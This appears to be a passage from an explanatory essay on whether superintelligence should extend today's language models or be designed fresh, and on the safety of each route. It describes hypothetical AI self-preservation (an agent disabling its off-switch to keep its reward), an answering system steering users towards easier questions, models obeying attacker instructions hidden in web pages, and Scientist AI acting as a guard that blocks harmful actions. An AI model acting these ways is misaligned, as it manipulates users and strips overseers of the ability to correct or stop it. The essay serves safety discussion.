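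Sutton's essay is a clear argument against foundations built on a person's ideas about how thinking works, such as the five designed layers of mind in Yudkowsky's seed AI. It is a much weaker objection to systems like AlphaGo Zero, whose designers supplied a way to learn and very little else.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but say it does not count against specialisation. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program can still do better by working only on proteins.

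Genewein and colleagues qualify the lesson by noting that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress usually comes from searching more efficiently. Chess programs combine search with good estimates of which positions are promising. A system can learn to make these estimates from human examples or from its own experience, and the lesson does not show which is better for problems without a clear winner.

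### The safety of each route

Supporters of a fresh design hope to build safety in from the beginning. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed one such design, called Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions, with estimates of its own uncertainty. It would have no goals in the world, and therefore no reason to resist being switched off.

Genewein and colleagues explain why restricting an AI to answering questions is harder than it sounds. Its answers still affect the world. If it learns to minimize its prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer its users towards easier questions. Customers would also press developers to let it act, because a system that can do the work is worth more than one that only gives advice.

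Researchers in the agent-foundations programme, long associated with MIRI, try to work out mathematically how an ideal agent should behave before anyone builds a powerful one. One of their problems is *corrigibility*, or getting an agent to accept correction. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off. It then gains by disabling the switch. Its designers could remove this incentive by awarding it the missing 10 points whenever they switch it off. But if they award 11, it will try to get itself switched off, and at exactly 10 it has no reason to keep the switch working. Genewein and colleagues describe the existing solutions to such problems as largely theoretical, and turning them into guarantees for real systems remains an open challenge.

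Starting from human data has a safety advantage that a fresh design would lack. A language model already represents many human concepts, so people can give it instructions in words and read at least some of its reasoning. Schut and colleagues had to do a great deal of work to extract a few of AlphaZero's concepts, even for a board game. A superintelligence designed from scratch might have no concepts of harm and consent, and if it had worked out its own, it might be much harder to understand or correct.

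Sutskever suspects that alignment is difficult partly because current systems generalise unreliably, including when they learn what people value. If he is right, a better learner might grasp human values from fewer examples and apply them more sensibly in new situations. But it might also understand those values well and still pursue something else.

Extension also lets people learn from each generation of systems before building the next. Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever largely agreed, and said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want a more formal version of this, in which AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent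 their systems become and put safeguards in place before each step up.

Extending human-level AI in steps helps only if the failures of one generation resemble those of the next and people have time to respond. Recursive improvement could leave them too little time. Extension can also carry old weaknesses forward. Current models sometimes follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable in a good predictor trained on varied text. If so, a superintelligence built on such a predictor could have the same flaw.

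Developers could combine the two approaches. Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guard that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The agent could extend today's models, and the guard could be a system designed for safety.
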